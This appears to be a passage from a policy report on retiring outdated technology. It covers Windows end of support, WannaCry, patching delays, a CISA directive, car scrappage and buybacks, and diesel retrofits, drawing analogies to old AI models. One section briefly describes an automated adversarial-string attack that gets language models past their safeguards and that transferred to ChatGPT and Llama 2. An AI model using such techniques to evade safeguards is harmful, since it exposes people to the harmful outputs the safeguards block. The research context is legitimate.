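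Neither system lost its users suddenly. In the year before support ended, both shares were falling fast enough to halve in about two years. Over the following year or so, the halving time was about 16 months. XP's decline then slowed to a halving time of about 20 months, as one would expect if the users quickest to switch leave first. The end of support seems to have sped up the decline only moderately, and sales of new PCs may explain part of the change. These figures don't follow the same machines over time, so they are not true survival curves.

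Estimates from web traffic can be badly wrong in any one month. TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* points out that StatCounter only approximates the number of users, which only Microsoft knows. StatCounter samples visits to a set of websites, so a PC that someone uses all day counts for more than one that is rarely online, and a factory computer that never opens a web page doesn't count at all.

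In February 2026, StatCounter's figure for Windows 10 fell by 9.5 percentage points to 26.27%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). By August it was back at about 30%, but so many people are unlikely to have reinstalled an old system. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) says that sudden jumps on a single continent had distorted the figures in several earlier months. The September fall to 27.77% is more believable because it appeared in every region. Measured from August 2025 to February 2026, Windows 10's decline would have given a halving time of less than eight months.

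Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, reported in July that an estimated 16.9% of Windows PCs ran Windows 10, little more than half of StatCounter's August figure. The average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known, unfixed flaws as the average Windows 11 device. These flaw counts measure how exposed the machines were, not how often they were attacked.

XP is still in use. Its share of Windows desktops was 0.22% in October 2025, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*, and 0.05% in September 2026. If there are a billion Windows PCs, 0.05% is 500,000 machines. But StatCounter had put XP at 0.14% a month earlier, so a number this small shows that some XP machines are still online, but little more.

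### What an extension costs

Microsoft sells fixes for serious security flaws in Windows 10 under the name Extended Security Updates (ESU). ESU does not include new features or general technical support.

Businesses pay 61 dollars per device for the first year of extended security updates, and the price doubles each year for up to three years, according to Microsoft's *Cost and coverage*. The total for all three years is 427 dollars. A business that joins late must also pay for the years it missed. According to WindowsForum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026), many business fleets were still on Windows 10 in November 2026, when the programme was in its second year and cost 122 dollars for existing customers and 183 dollars for new ones. Microsoft charges nothing extra for Windows 10 machines that run in its own cloud, so a business can avoid the fee by buying that service instead.

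ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate* compares these prices with the $25, $50 and $100 that Microsoft charged for Windows 7. Those were the Enterprise edition rates. Businesses with the Professional edition paid twice as much, so their prices rose only about 22% from Windows 7 to Windows 10.

Home users have much easier terms. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* lists three ways to enrol: syncing PC settings for free, redeeming 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points, or paying 30 dollars once. One licence covers up to 10 devices but excludes commercial use. In the European Economic Area, people only need to sign in with a Microsoft account, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*.

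Microsoft had planned to end the consumer programme in October 2026. On 25 June it extended the programme to 12 October 2027 without a press release, by adding a note to a blog post and editing its support page, as Bissett (2026) describes in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*. Devices already in the programme moved to the new date automatically, according to *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (Tom's Hardware). Users who had paid 30 dollars got a second year at no extra cost, while business terms stayed the same.

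Because the announcement was quiet, some owners may never have heard about the extension and may have replaced a PC sooner than they needed to. Even Bissett's website, which tracks end-of-support dates, kept the old date on four pages for 76 days after the announcement.

On 8 September 2026 Microsoft released a very large set of fixes, including two for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Windows 10 PCs not enrolled in the programme received none of that month's fixes. Owners who enrol later get the fixes released since October 2025, but their PCs remain exposed until they do.

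### Whether rising prices end use or pay for delay

A rising price for extended support can pay for a delay in replacing old PCs and then end the delay. Suppose a firm's PC can't run Windows 11, which requires newer security hardware, and a replacement costs 800 dollars and lasts five years. Putting off the purchase for a year saves the firm roughly 160 dollars. Extended support costs 61 dollars in the first year and 122 dollars in the second, so it is worth buying in both. In the third year it costs 244 dollars, so the firm does better to replace the PC. A firm that joined only in the second year would owe 183 dollars for both years, so it would do better to replace the PC straight away.

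Microsoft charges for security fixes, not for using Windows 10, so a firm can stop paying and keep the PC. A higher price makes this more tempting, and can therefore increase the number of unprotected machines as well as the number of replacements. A charge for using the old system, whether or not the owner bought fixes, would avoid this side effect but would be far harder to collect.

There is little evidence on what owners do. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributed the autumn's migration mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. The timing fits, since StatCounter's estimate of Windows 10's share fell by more than two percentage points in both September and October, just as the price for businesses was about to double. But StatCounter's figures combine businesses with home users, who could stay for free. WinFuture suggests that improvements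 to Windows 11 may also have persuaded people to move.

There is slightly more evidence that free support leads to delay. *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026) includes a poll in which 68% of participants said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027. The participants were readers of a Windows news site who chose to take part, and some would probably have stayed even without any fixes.

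Comparing schools with businesses would better test the effect of price, because Microsoft charges schools only $1 per device for the first year, $2 for the second and $4 for the third. If schools with similar PCs leave Windows 10 much more slowly than businesses do, price probably matters a lot.

A buyer can pay for extra support and still fail to replace its old machines in time. In April 2014 the British government paid Microsoft about 5.5 million pounds for one more year of XP fixes across the public sector. It did not renew the deal in 2015, although many public bodies still had XP machines. In 2017 about 5% of computers in the National Health Service (NHS) still ran XP.

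### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a computer worm called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted people's files and displayed a ransom demand. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

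Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although early reports blamed XP. The security company Kaspersky Lab found Windows 7 on about 98% of the infected computers in its data. BitSight, which rates companies' security, observed a different group of machines and put the share at 67%.

Microsoft had released a fix for Windows 7 on 14 March, 59 days before the WannaCry attack. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool, developed by the US National Security Agency, that exploited the same flaw. WannaCry used that tool. Windows 7 machines with the March fix were safe from this method of infection.

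XP had no free fix until Microsoft made an exception and released one just after the WannaCry outbreak began. Even so, XP machines played little part in spreading the worm. The security company Kryptos Logic found in tests that they usually crashed before WannaCry could install itself. A better-written worm could have infected them.

Later that year, the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, investigated the attack on the NHS. It reported that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 without the fix, and that the NHS's IT body had sent warnings in March and April. Installing the free fix on the newer Windows 7 machines would therefore have prevented most of the infections, whereas replacing every XP machine in the NHS before May 2017 would have prevented few.

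### How long fixes take to reach machines

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) measured this delay using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. They studied 1,593 security flaws in 10 common programs, including web browsers and document readers, and estimated how the share of vulnerable machines fell after each fix came out. By the time attackers had a working method of exploiting a flaw, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable machines had the fix.

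Fixes reached half of a program's users significantly sooner when the program updated itself than when users had to act. Security professionals installed fixes faster than other people, which suggests that knowledge and attention also matter. Some machines stayed vulnerable even after an update because an old copy of the program remained on the disk or a second program contained the same faulty code. When two programs shared a flaw, the second fix could come up to 118 days after the first.

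Websites seem to be at least as far behind. In *Our (in)Secure Web* (2021), Demir, Urban and colleagues followed 5.6 million sites for 18 months and identified 246 software products from the traces they leave on web pages. Almost every site used outdated software, and 95% used at least one product with a known vulnerability. The 95% figure probably overstates the danger, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number, and a site may never use the faulty part of a product.

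Organisations also leave flaws unfixed in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and the gateways through which staff connect from home. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, over the year, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices that attackers were known to exploit, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Many of these organisations have security staff, unlike the owners of forgotten websites. Programs that run AI models have a similar problem with age, as the count of exposed Ollama servers showed.

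### An order to remove unsupported devices

On 5 February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support. CISA acted in coordination with the Office of Management and Budget, according to TechSpot.

A firewall or router is an attractive target because it faces the public internet and handles traffic for a whole network. A US–British fact sheet published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center warns that hackers working for foreign states exploit unsupported devices to enter networks, stay there and steal sensitive data.

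The directive gives agencies time to find the devices before they have to remove them. The first three deadlines in the table come from Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* and are counted from the day the directive was issued.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2026 | List every device that appears on CISA's end-of-support list |
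| 5 February 2027 | Remove and replace devices whose support had already ended |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the other unsupported devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding such devices |

Agencies must also immediately update any device that can still run a supported version of its software, unless the update would disrupt an essential function. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* also describes a 24-month schedule.

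By early December 2026 only the inventory deadline had passed. CISA does not appear to have published how many devices agencies have found or removed, so it is too early to judge the order by its results. An earlier CISA directive, which set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to exploit, gives some reason for optimism. BitSight found in 2024 that federal agencies met those deadlines considerably more often than other organisations did, though agencies may have been quicker to fix such flaws even without the directive.

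The order's main limitation is that it covers only federal civilian agencies, not the armed forces, intelligence agencies, state governments or private companies. CISA can only advise companies to follow it. An old router removed from a government office could also stay in use elsewhere unless the agency destroys it.

Even so, CISA's directive takes the decision about whether to accept the risk away from the agencies, whereas Microsoft leaves it to the owner of a Windows 10 PC. CISA can do this because it has legal authority over the agencies and can require them to report what they own. A government that wanted to remove an old open-weight model from its own offices could use the same method, starting with an inventory, but it would have no comparable list of the copies on private machines.

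### Where AI models differ

Windows XP's code and an AI model's weights stay the same as they age, while attackers learn more about them. When researchers find a flaw in Windows, Microsoft fixes it in the supported versions, so an unsupported version accumulates more unfixed flaws every month. Attackers can also study a fix for the new version to learn where to look for the same flaw in the old one.

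AI developers rarely repair a released version of a model in this way, and usually release a new version and leave the old weights alone. When a developer stops supporting an open-weight model, the model therefore loses much less than Windows 10 did in October 2025, because it wasn't getting monthly fixes. The closest thing to a Windows fix is a change to the filters around a hosted model, which a provider can make for as long as it runs the model.

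Attacks on models do improve, however. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic way to find strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests. Some strings found using small open models also worked on ChatGPT and on Llama 2, which Meta had released days before the paper came out. A provider can block such strings on its servers, but a downloaded copy of Llama 2 still has the same weights, and anyone who can send it requests now has a better way to get past its safeguards.

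Some harm from AI models involves no attacker. A chatbot that gives careless medical advice will make the same kinds of mistakes in its third year as in its first. Its risk per conversation doesn't necessarily rise when support ends, although its advice can become outdated as medicine changes. The case for replacing it depends on how much better the new model is, not on how long ago the developer stopped supporting the old one.

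Unlike people who keep an old AI model for its weak safeguards, most owners of an old Windows PC want to keep intruders out, so they have their own reason to install a fix that is free and easy. WannaCry spread because many Windows users had not got round to doing so.

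## Cars: how fleets turn over and what a buyback achieved

Owners have to register their cars, so economists can track a national fleet from sale to scrapping, whereas nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly how many PCs still run Windows 10. Governments have also paid people to give up old cars, and several studies have measured what one large American scheme in 2009 achieved for the money it spent.

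### When an owner scraps a car

Most cars reach the end of their lives when something expensive breaks. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the owner's choice in 1982, and Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, restates his rule. The owner scraps the car if

*P* − *S* < *R*,

where *P* is the car's market value in working order, *S* is its value as scrap and *R* is the cost of the repair. Suppose a car would sell for 3,000 dollars in working order and 500 dollars as scrap. A repair costing 2,000 dollars is worth doing, but one costing 2,800 dollars is not.

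The rule applies whether or not the present owner still wants the car. Someone who is tired of a car that is worth repairing will sell it, and the next owner will drive it, so trading in an old car seldom retires it. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) notes that the last person to decide whether to scrap a car is often a mechanic, a dealer or a towing company, who can repair it more cheaply than an ordinary driver. People who own a car aged 16 or more keep it for only 1.6 years on average.

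### How long American cars last

As a car ages, its value falls and its repairs get more expensive, so it is more likely to be scrapped. The table uses American registrations from 1999 to 2009, which Jacobsen and van Benthem collected. The last column compounds the yearly scrap rates, starting with cars one year old.

| Age of car | Average value (2009 dollars) | Scrapped during the year | Share still in use |
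|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,305 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 5 | 11,332 | 1.7% | 94% |
| 10 | 4,960 | 4.0% | 81% |
| 15 | 2,668 | 10.3% | 54% |
| 19 | 1,968 | 14.5% | 31% |

At these rates, half the cars are gone before they turn 16. The rates come from cars of many model years, so no single group of cars followed this exact path. The figures also count a car as scrapped if it left the country or its owner stopped registering it, but exports made up only about 5% of the total.

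Cars become more likely to leave the fleet as they wear out, whereas the remaining members of the invented group of AI users at the start became less and less likely to leave. A car is about nine times more likely to leave at age 19 than at age 2, so a buyback of very old cars pays for many that would soon have left anyway.

American cars now last longer than the table suggests. According to Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026), scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 were about one-fifth lower than in the previous 15 years, which kept about 22 million extra vehicles on the road. If every scrappage rate in the table's period had been one-fifth lower, about 62% of cars would have reached age 15 and 40% age 19.

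The average age of the American fleet has risen too, from 10.4 years in 2008 to 13 by early 2026, according to 헤럴드경제's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper article that cites Japan's *Nikkei*. An industry factbook described in Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* gives a slightly lower figure. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) puts the average at 12.8 years in 2025, when Americans had 289 million cars and light trucks and scrapped 4.5% of them a year, or about 13 million. These averages cover cars still in use, so they are lower than the age at which a typical car is scrapped.

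Better engineering explains part of the increase, and the price of a replacement explains another part. The average new car in the United States now costs more than 52,000 dollars, as Kirchner (2026) reports in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, and high interest rates on car loans add to that cost. In Gruenspecht's rule, expensive new cars raise *P*, the value of a working old car, which makes more repairs worthwhile.

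### The Gruenspecht effect

A government can cause the same delay by accident. If it requires new cars to be cleaner, they cost more to build, so some buyers choose used cars instead. Used cars rise in value, so their owners repair some they would otherwise have scrapped. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect. In the example above, if a new rule raised the value of the working car from 3,000 to 3,400 dollars, the 2,800-dollar repair would become worthwhile, and an old car without the new equipment would stay on the road.

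Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, give what they believe is the first formal proof. In their simplest model, everyone has one car, which lasts one period as new and at most one more as used. Between the two periods, the owner learns the repair cost, *k*. Scrap is worth nothing, so the owner repairs the car only if *k* is below the price of a used car, *p*. Let *H*(*p*) be the share of cars whose repair costs less than *p*. Used cars then make up *H*(*p*)/(1 + *H*(*p*)) of the fleet.

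Drivers differ in how much extra they would pay for a new car, and *G*(*x*) is the share who would pay less than *x*. A new car costs *ψ*, but its buyer avoids paying *p* for a used one and can expect to make *H*(*p*)(*p* − *k̄*) from selling it later, where *k̄* is the average cost of the repairs worth doing. The market balances when the supply of used cars equals the demand for them:

*H*(*p*)/(1 + *H*(*p*)) = *G*(*ψ* − *p* − *H*(*p*)(*p* − *k̄*)).

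A higher *p* increases the left side and reduces the right side, so the two sides are equal at only one price. When a rule raises *ψ*, more drivers want used cars, so *p* rises until enough owners repair their cars to meet the demand, and the share scrapped, 1 − *H*(*p*), falls.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose repair costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 dollars, and the extra amount drivers would pay for a new car is spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 dollars. If a new car costs 13,000 dollars, a used one sells for about 5,030 dollars, and owners scrap 50% of cars after the first period. If a new rule adds 1,000 dollars to the price of a new car, the used price rises to about 5,450 dollars and owners scrap only 45%.

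In the short run, the delay can outweigh the benefit of cleaner new cars. Stavins reports Gruenspecht's estimates for the 1981 American exhaust standards, which reduced new-car sales by 2–5% over five years. Over the first four years, total carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. After about six years, emissions of all three were below the level expected without the standards, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below it.

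Jacobsen and van Benthem used changes in the price of petrol to measure how strongly owners respond to used-car prices. Comparing used-car prices directly with scrap rates could mislead, because a rise in mechanics' wages, for example, can affect both. When petrol rose by 1 dollar a gallon, used cars in the most efficient quarter gained about 1,400 dollars in value relative to those in the least efficient quarter. Owners then scrapped fewer of the most efficient cars and more of the least efficient ones.

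From these differences, they estimated that a 1% rise in a car's value reduces its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7%. For cars aged 10 to 19, the reduction was about 0.6%. If 15-year-old cars became 10% more valuable, the share that owners scrap each year would therefore fall from 10.3% to about 9.7%.

The researchers used their estimates to simulate stricter American fuel-economy standards. Tightening the rules from 35 miles per gallon in 2020 to 54.5 in 2025 was expected to save about 7.1 billion gallons of petrol by 2025, but old cars stayed in use longer, which reduced the saving to about 6.2 billion. Across the main simulations, 13–16% of the expected savings were lost. This loss is less certain than the measured response of owners, because it also depends on how readily buyers switch between new and used cars. Changing that and other assumptions gave losses from 6.6% to 21.4%.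 Most of the saving remains even at the highest estimate, so the Gruenspecht effect is a reason to add a policy for old cars while keeping the standards for new ones.

The effect should also work in reverse. The US Department of Transportation replaced the Biden administration's fuel-economy standards in September 2026 (Jha, 2026, *US finalises revised vehicle fuel economy standards*). If the new rules make new cars cheaper, owners should scrap old ones a little sooner, which would offset part of any extra fuel the new cars burn.

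### Rules that bind only new products

Exhaust and fuel-economy standards are examples of grandfathering because they do not apply to cars already on the road. Stavins found similar rules throughout American law, including those for power stations, water treatment, workplaces and buildings.

Such rules have advantages. It is often cheaper to build a pollution control into a new product than to add one to an old product, and many people think it unfair to change the rules after someone has bought something. Such rules also tend to meet less political opposition. In the 1960s, California's car owners fought off an order to fit pollution controls to existing cars, although the state later made owners of diesel trucks add filters. People who will buy a car in five years do not organise against a rule that will raise its price. Established companies may even welcome strict rules for new factories,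 because these make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

Power stations show how much these rules can delay replacement. Under the US Clean Air Act, new coal plants had to meet standards that old ones were exempt from. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Another found that companies ran their old plants harder because the equipment that removed sulphur dioxide made new ones expensive to operate. A major improvement to an old plant could also end its exemption, so companies had a reason to avoid even improvements that would have reduced pollution.

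But an older fleet does not always pollute more. The study that found the 22% increase mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions, perhaps because new coal plants had stopped becoming more efficient in the 1970s. Cars, as a source of smog, meet all three conditions under which Stavins concludes that grandfathering does the most damage: they last a long time, new ones are much cleaner, and old ones get dirtier with age.

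### How much of the pollution comes from old cars

New American cars emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than those of the 1960s, and exhaust standards caused most of that decline, according to Jacobsen and colleagues. The remaining pollution comes mostly from old cars. In Colorado in 2014, cars more than 10 years old produced 70–80% of the air pollution from the cars tested, and cars more than 15 years old produced 30–50%.

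Old cars are dirtier partly because manufacturers built them to weaker standards, and partly because their catalytic converters and other emission controls deteriorate. An old car therefore emits more in total than a newer one, even though it travels less. The Colorado figures may understate the problem elsewhere, because the state tested exhausts and made owners of the worst cars repair them.

Cars over 15 years old produced only about 10% of the carbon dioxide from cars in Colorado, because fuel consumption hardly changes as a car ages and has improved much less between generations than emissions of other pollutants have. Scrapping old cars can therefore make a city's air much cleaner while doing little for the climate.

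Annual registration fees could encourage Americans to scrap the dirtiest cars, but on average they encourage people to keep them. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the owner of an 18-year-old car paid about 40 dollars a year less than the owner of a 4-year-old one, although the older car did about 700 dollars more damage through air pollution. In their simulation, fees that matched the damage from each type and age of car led owners to scrap nearly all cars aged 25 or more, and produced benefits worth around 300 billion dollars. Charging such fees only on new cars made matters worse, because it kept old cars in use.

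Unlike a payment, a fee affects every owner and raises money. Its main drawback is that it would burden poorer households more, because they tend to own the older cars. A government could return the revenue to these households, and they would also gain more from cleaner air because they are more likely to live near busy roads. Some would still lose a car they need for work, which helps explain why politicians have preferred to pay owners.

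### Old cars that go abroad

A car that leaves one country's fleet may join another's. Mexico had banned nearly all used-car imports, but in August 2005 it began to admit cars between 10 and 15 years old from the United States and Canada. By 2008, more than 2.5 million vehicles had crossed from the United States, according to the researchers' summary in Access Magazine. That was about 1% of the American fleet and equal to more than 11% of the Mexican fleet.

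Davis and Kahn (2010), in *International Trade in Used Vehicles*, found that exporting used cars from the United States to Mexico tended to lower average emissions per mile in both countries, because the exported cars were dirtier than the typical American car but cleaner than the typical Mexican one. Yet total emissions over the cars' lifetimes rose, because Mexicans retire few vehicles and many of the imports stayed in use for years after an American owner would have scrapped them.

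An official who looked only at American figures would have seen a group of old, dirty cars disappear. Mexico's fleet is still considerably older than the American one, with an average age of 16.2 years at the end of 2025, according to Integrate Data Facts' *Mexico’s Vehicles in Operation Reach Record 36.1 Million at Year-End 2025* (2026). A buyback that resold the cars it collected could increase total pollution.

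### Cash for Clunkers

In the summer of 2009, during a deep recession, the US government offered people money to replace an old car with a more efficient new one. The scheme was officially called the Car Allowance Rebate System but soon became known as Cash for Clunkers. Congress wanted it to support car makers and reduce fuel use, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

The old vehicle had to be drivable and less than 25 years old, and the owner had to have registered and insured it for at least a year. Most old vehicles also needed an official fuel economy of 18 miles per gallon or less. The new vehicle's list price could not exceed $45,000. The payment depended on the type of new vehicle and how much more efficient it was than the old one, with separate terms for the largest work trucks.

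| New vehicle | Minimum miles per gallon | Improvement needed for 3,500 dollars | Improvement needed for 4,500 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 22 | 4–9 miles per gallon | 10 or more |
| Sport utility vehicle, small van or pickup | 18 | 2–4 miles per gallon | 5 or more |
| Large van or pickup | 15 | 1 mile per gallon | 2 or more |

These terms made some fuel savings much more expensive than others. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would save about 240 gallons a year by trading an 18-mile-per-gallon car for a 28-mile-per-gallon one, and would receive $4,500. The same driver would save fewer than 60 gallons a year by trading a 14-mile-per-gallon pickup for a 15-mile-per-gallon one, and would receive $3,500.

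The dealer took the payment off the price of the new vehicle and then had to destroy the old car's engine. A mechanic drained the oil, poured in a solution of sodium silicate and ran the engine until it seized. A scrapyard could sell many of the other parts before crushing or shredding the rest. Destroying the engine kept the old car from reaching another driver in the United States or Mexico.

Buyers used up the first 1 billion dollars in about a week, and Congress added another 2 billion. By the time the scheme closed on 24 August, after about a month, it had replaced about 678,000 vehicles for 2.85 billion dollars, or roughly 4,200 dollars each. The old vehicles averaged about 16 miles per gallon and the new ones about 25. Jacobsen and van Benthem's figures imply that Americans normally scrapped nearly 8 million vehicles a year at the time, so the scheme scrapped about a normal month's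 worth.

### How many sales the scheme added

*The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2012) compares American cities that had many eligible old cars in 2008 with cities that had few. The buyback should have had a larger effect in the first group, while the recession and other national events affected both. The paper estimates that the buyback led to about 370,000 additional purchases in July and August 2009. Almost all of these were purchases that people would otherwise have made in the following months. By March 2010, later declines had cancelled out nearly all the extra sales in the cities with more eligible cars.

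*Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"* (Li, Linn and Spiller, 2013) used Canada for comparison because it had a similar car market but no scheme of this size. It also found about 370,000 additional sales during the two months, but when it included later months, it could not rule out that the scheme had added no sales overall. About 45% of the money went to people who would have bought a new vehicle in July or August anyway. The result is fairly convincing because two such different methods agree.

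The scheme did very little to increase car sales, but it led to more additional retirements than additional sales. It destroyed the cars that were traded in, including those whose owners would have bought a new car that month anyway. Without the scheme, a buyer who traded in a working 14-year-old car would usually have passed it on to another driver. At the scrap rates in the table, about half of all 14-year-old cars would still have been in use five years later.

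Destroying so many cars could have raised the price of other used cars and led their owners to keep them longer, as in the Gruenspecht effect. Any such effect was probably small. Jacobsen and van Benthem cite a study by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer that found no significant change in used-car prices.

How much the scheme helped the climate depends largely on how many years of driving in old cars it prevented. Replacing a car that gets 16 miles per gallon with one that gets 25 saves about 270 gallons over 12,000 miles, or about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a car driven that far each year. If the payment of 4,200 dollars brought the replacement forward by only seven months, it cost about 3,000 dollars per tonne. If the old car would have run for another five years, the cost was about 350 dollars per tonne, or about 175 if it would have run for ten. This rough calculation leaves out other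 pollutants and the emissions from building the new car.

In a fuller analysis, Li, Linn and Spiller estimated that the scheme would prevent 9 to 28.2 million tons of carbon dioxide, at a cost of 92 to 288 dollars per ton after subtracting the value of reductions in other pollutants. In 2010, the US government's central estimate of the damage from a ton was about 21 dollars, which made the scheme look very wasteful. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency raised its estimate to about 190 dollars, in the middle of their range. At that value the scheme might have been worth its cost, although there were cheaper ways to prevent the same emissions.

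The scheme's rules limited what it could do for air quality. It selected vehicles by fuel economy, which is a poor guide to how dirty their exhaust is, and excluded those over 25 years old. It also required people to buy a new car. Jacobsen and van Benthem's account suggests that the last owner of a very old car often repairs it himself and could not afford a new one even with 4,500 dollars off.

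### Which owners accept an offer

A simpler buyback pays a fixed amount for any old car and does not require the owner to buy a new one. In Gruenspecht's rule, the payment replaces the scrap value, *S*. The owner of the car worth 3,000 dollars in working order and 500 dollars as scrap will normally scrap it if a repair costs more than 2,500 dollars. If the government offers 1,500 dollars for the car, he will give it up once a repair costs more than 1,500 dollars.

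The payment leads to an additional retirement only when the repair would cost between 1,500 and 2,500 dollars. An owner with a larger repair bill would have scrapped the car anyway and just receives 1,000 dollars more. A higher payment would persuade more owners to give up cars that still run, but it would also give more money to owners who would have scrapped their cars without it.

Differences in how much people drive create a similar problem. Two cars may be worth the same to a dealer, but an owner who keeps one in a garage loses much less by giving it up than an owner who drives the other to work every day. *Clunkers or Junkers?* (Sandler, 2012) used mileage and exhaust-test records to compare cars sold to a long-running buyback in the San Francisco Bay Area with similar cars that remained in use. Owners tended to sell cars that they would have driven relatively little, so the scheme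 prevented less pollution than its managers had assumed from averages for cars of that age.

Cash for Clunkers required cars to be registered and insured, which excluded those that had stood unused for years, but a registered and insured car may still be driven very little. Basing payments on recent mileage would help if owners could not drive more just to qualify. Even so, a small payment can be worthwhile. Stavins reports that Gruenspecht estimated that paying 250 dollars for each 15-year-old car would result in lower emissions than under the 1981 standards. Gruenspecht made this estimate before any large scheme had shown which owners would accept, so it may have been too optimistic.

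### When people use the replacement more

Mexico ran a similar scheme for household appliances. From 2009 to 2012 it helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones, and it destroyed the old appliances. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared the electricity bills of households that had taken part with those of households that had not.

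A new refrigerator reduced a household's electricity use by about 8%, a quarter of the forecast reduction. New refrigerators were often larger or had extra features, and some of the old ones were less wasteful than the forecasts had assumed. A new air conditioner increased electricity use. Efficient air conditioners are cheaper to run, so people probably ran them for longer, and some of the old ones may have barely worked. The scheme cost more than $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented.

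A family that can afford to cool its home on a hot night has gained something, even though its electricity use has risen. But a government that pays for replacements to reduce pollution cannot count that comfort as a saving in emissions. Electricity bills also gave the researchers a direct measure of use, which the forecasts lacked. An engineer can measure in a laboratory how much power an air conditioner needs, but not how many hours a family will leave it on.

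### What a buyback needs

A short formula combines these results. Let *a* be the share of payments that cause an additional retirement and *L* the number of years by which they bring it forward. If the old unit does *d*₀ of harm a year and its replacement does *d*₁, the average payment prevents

*a* × *L* × (*d*₀ − *d*₁)

of harm. A buyback is worth its cost only if this exceeds the payment, leaving aside administration and any benefit to the owner.

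Jacobsen and colleagues estimated that, in the American fleet of 2000, a car aged 10 or more caused an average of $1,364 of pollution damage a year, compared with $486 for a newer car, including the pollution from building it. At that difference of $878 a year, a $4,200 payment would have to retire a car about 4.8 years early to break even, if every payment caused an early retirement. If only 55% did, those retirements would have to come about 8.7 years early on average. Few cars over 15 have that long left, so a buyback at this price would do better to choose dirty cars about 10 years old than the oldest ones on the road.

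The calculation holds only if the old unit goes out of use. If a dealer exports the car instead of destroying it, *L* may be zero worldwide, however clean the seller's new car is. A scrapyard can show an inspector a seized engine, but the owner of a downloaded AI model could accept a payment for deleting it and keep another copy.

A buyback can also increase pollution, even when a cleaner car replaces the old one, if the old car was driven much less than its replacement. A car driven a fifth as far as the average old car causes about 270 dollars of pollution damage a year. If the government buys and destroys it, the owner drives a newer car the usual distance, and nobody else drives less as a result, damage rises by more than 200 dollars a year.

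## Retrofit orders: California's diesel trucks and Tesla's Autopilot

A retrofit order keeps an old machine in use but requires somebody to change it, whereas Cash for Clunkers destroyed old cars. California ordered the owners of diesel trucks to fit soot filters and later to move to newer engines. In December 2023 Tesla, under pressure from the US road safety regulator, agreed to change the driver-assistance software in about two million cars. Changing each truck took a workshop visit and thousands of dollars, while Tesla sent its change over the internet for free.

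### A schedule by engine year

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, approved the Truck and Bus Regulation in December 2008. It applies to nearly all privately or federally owned diesel trucks and buses over 14,000 pounds (CARB, 2014). Unlike the rules for new cars, which exempt older ones, it covers vehicles already on the road. Engines from 2010 are more than 90% cleaner than those from the early 2000s or earlier, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Truck and Bus Regulation*.

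The table shows the schedule for trucks over 26,000 pounds, based mainly on dates from CARB and on Donahue Trucks' *Carb Regulations*, a dealer's guide. Every deadline fell on 1 January.

| Engine model year | Soot filter by | 2010 or newer engine by |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 and older | No filter stage | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | No filter stage | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
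| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | Usually factory-fitted | 2023 |

A filter traps soot in the exhaust and burns it off from time to time. Owners who fitted one to an engine from 1996–2006 could keep the engine for another eight years. The oldest engines could run unchanged until 2015 or 2016, probably because few had enough working life left to justify a filter. Owners of trucks between 14,001 and 26,000 pounds did not have to fit filters either, but they had to move to newer engines between 2015 and 2023.

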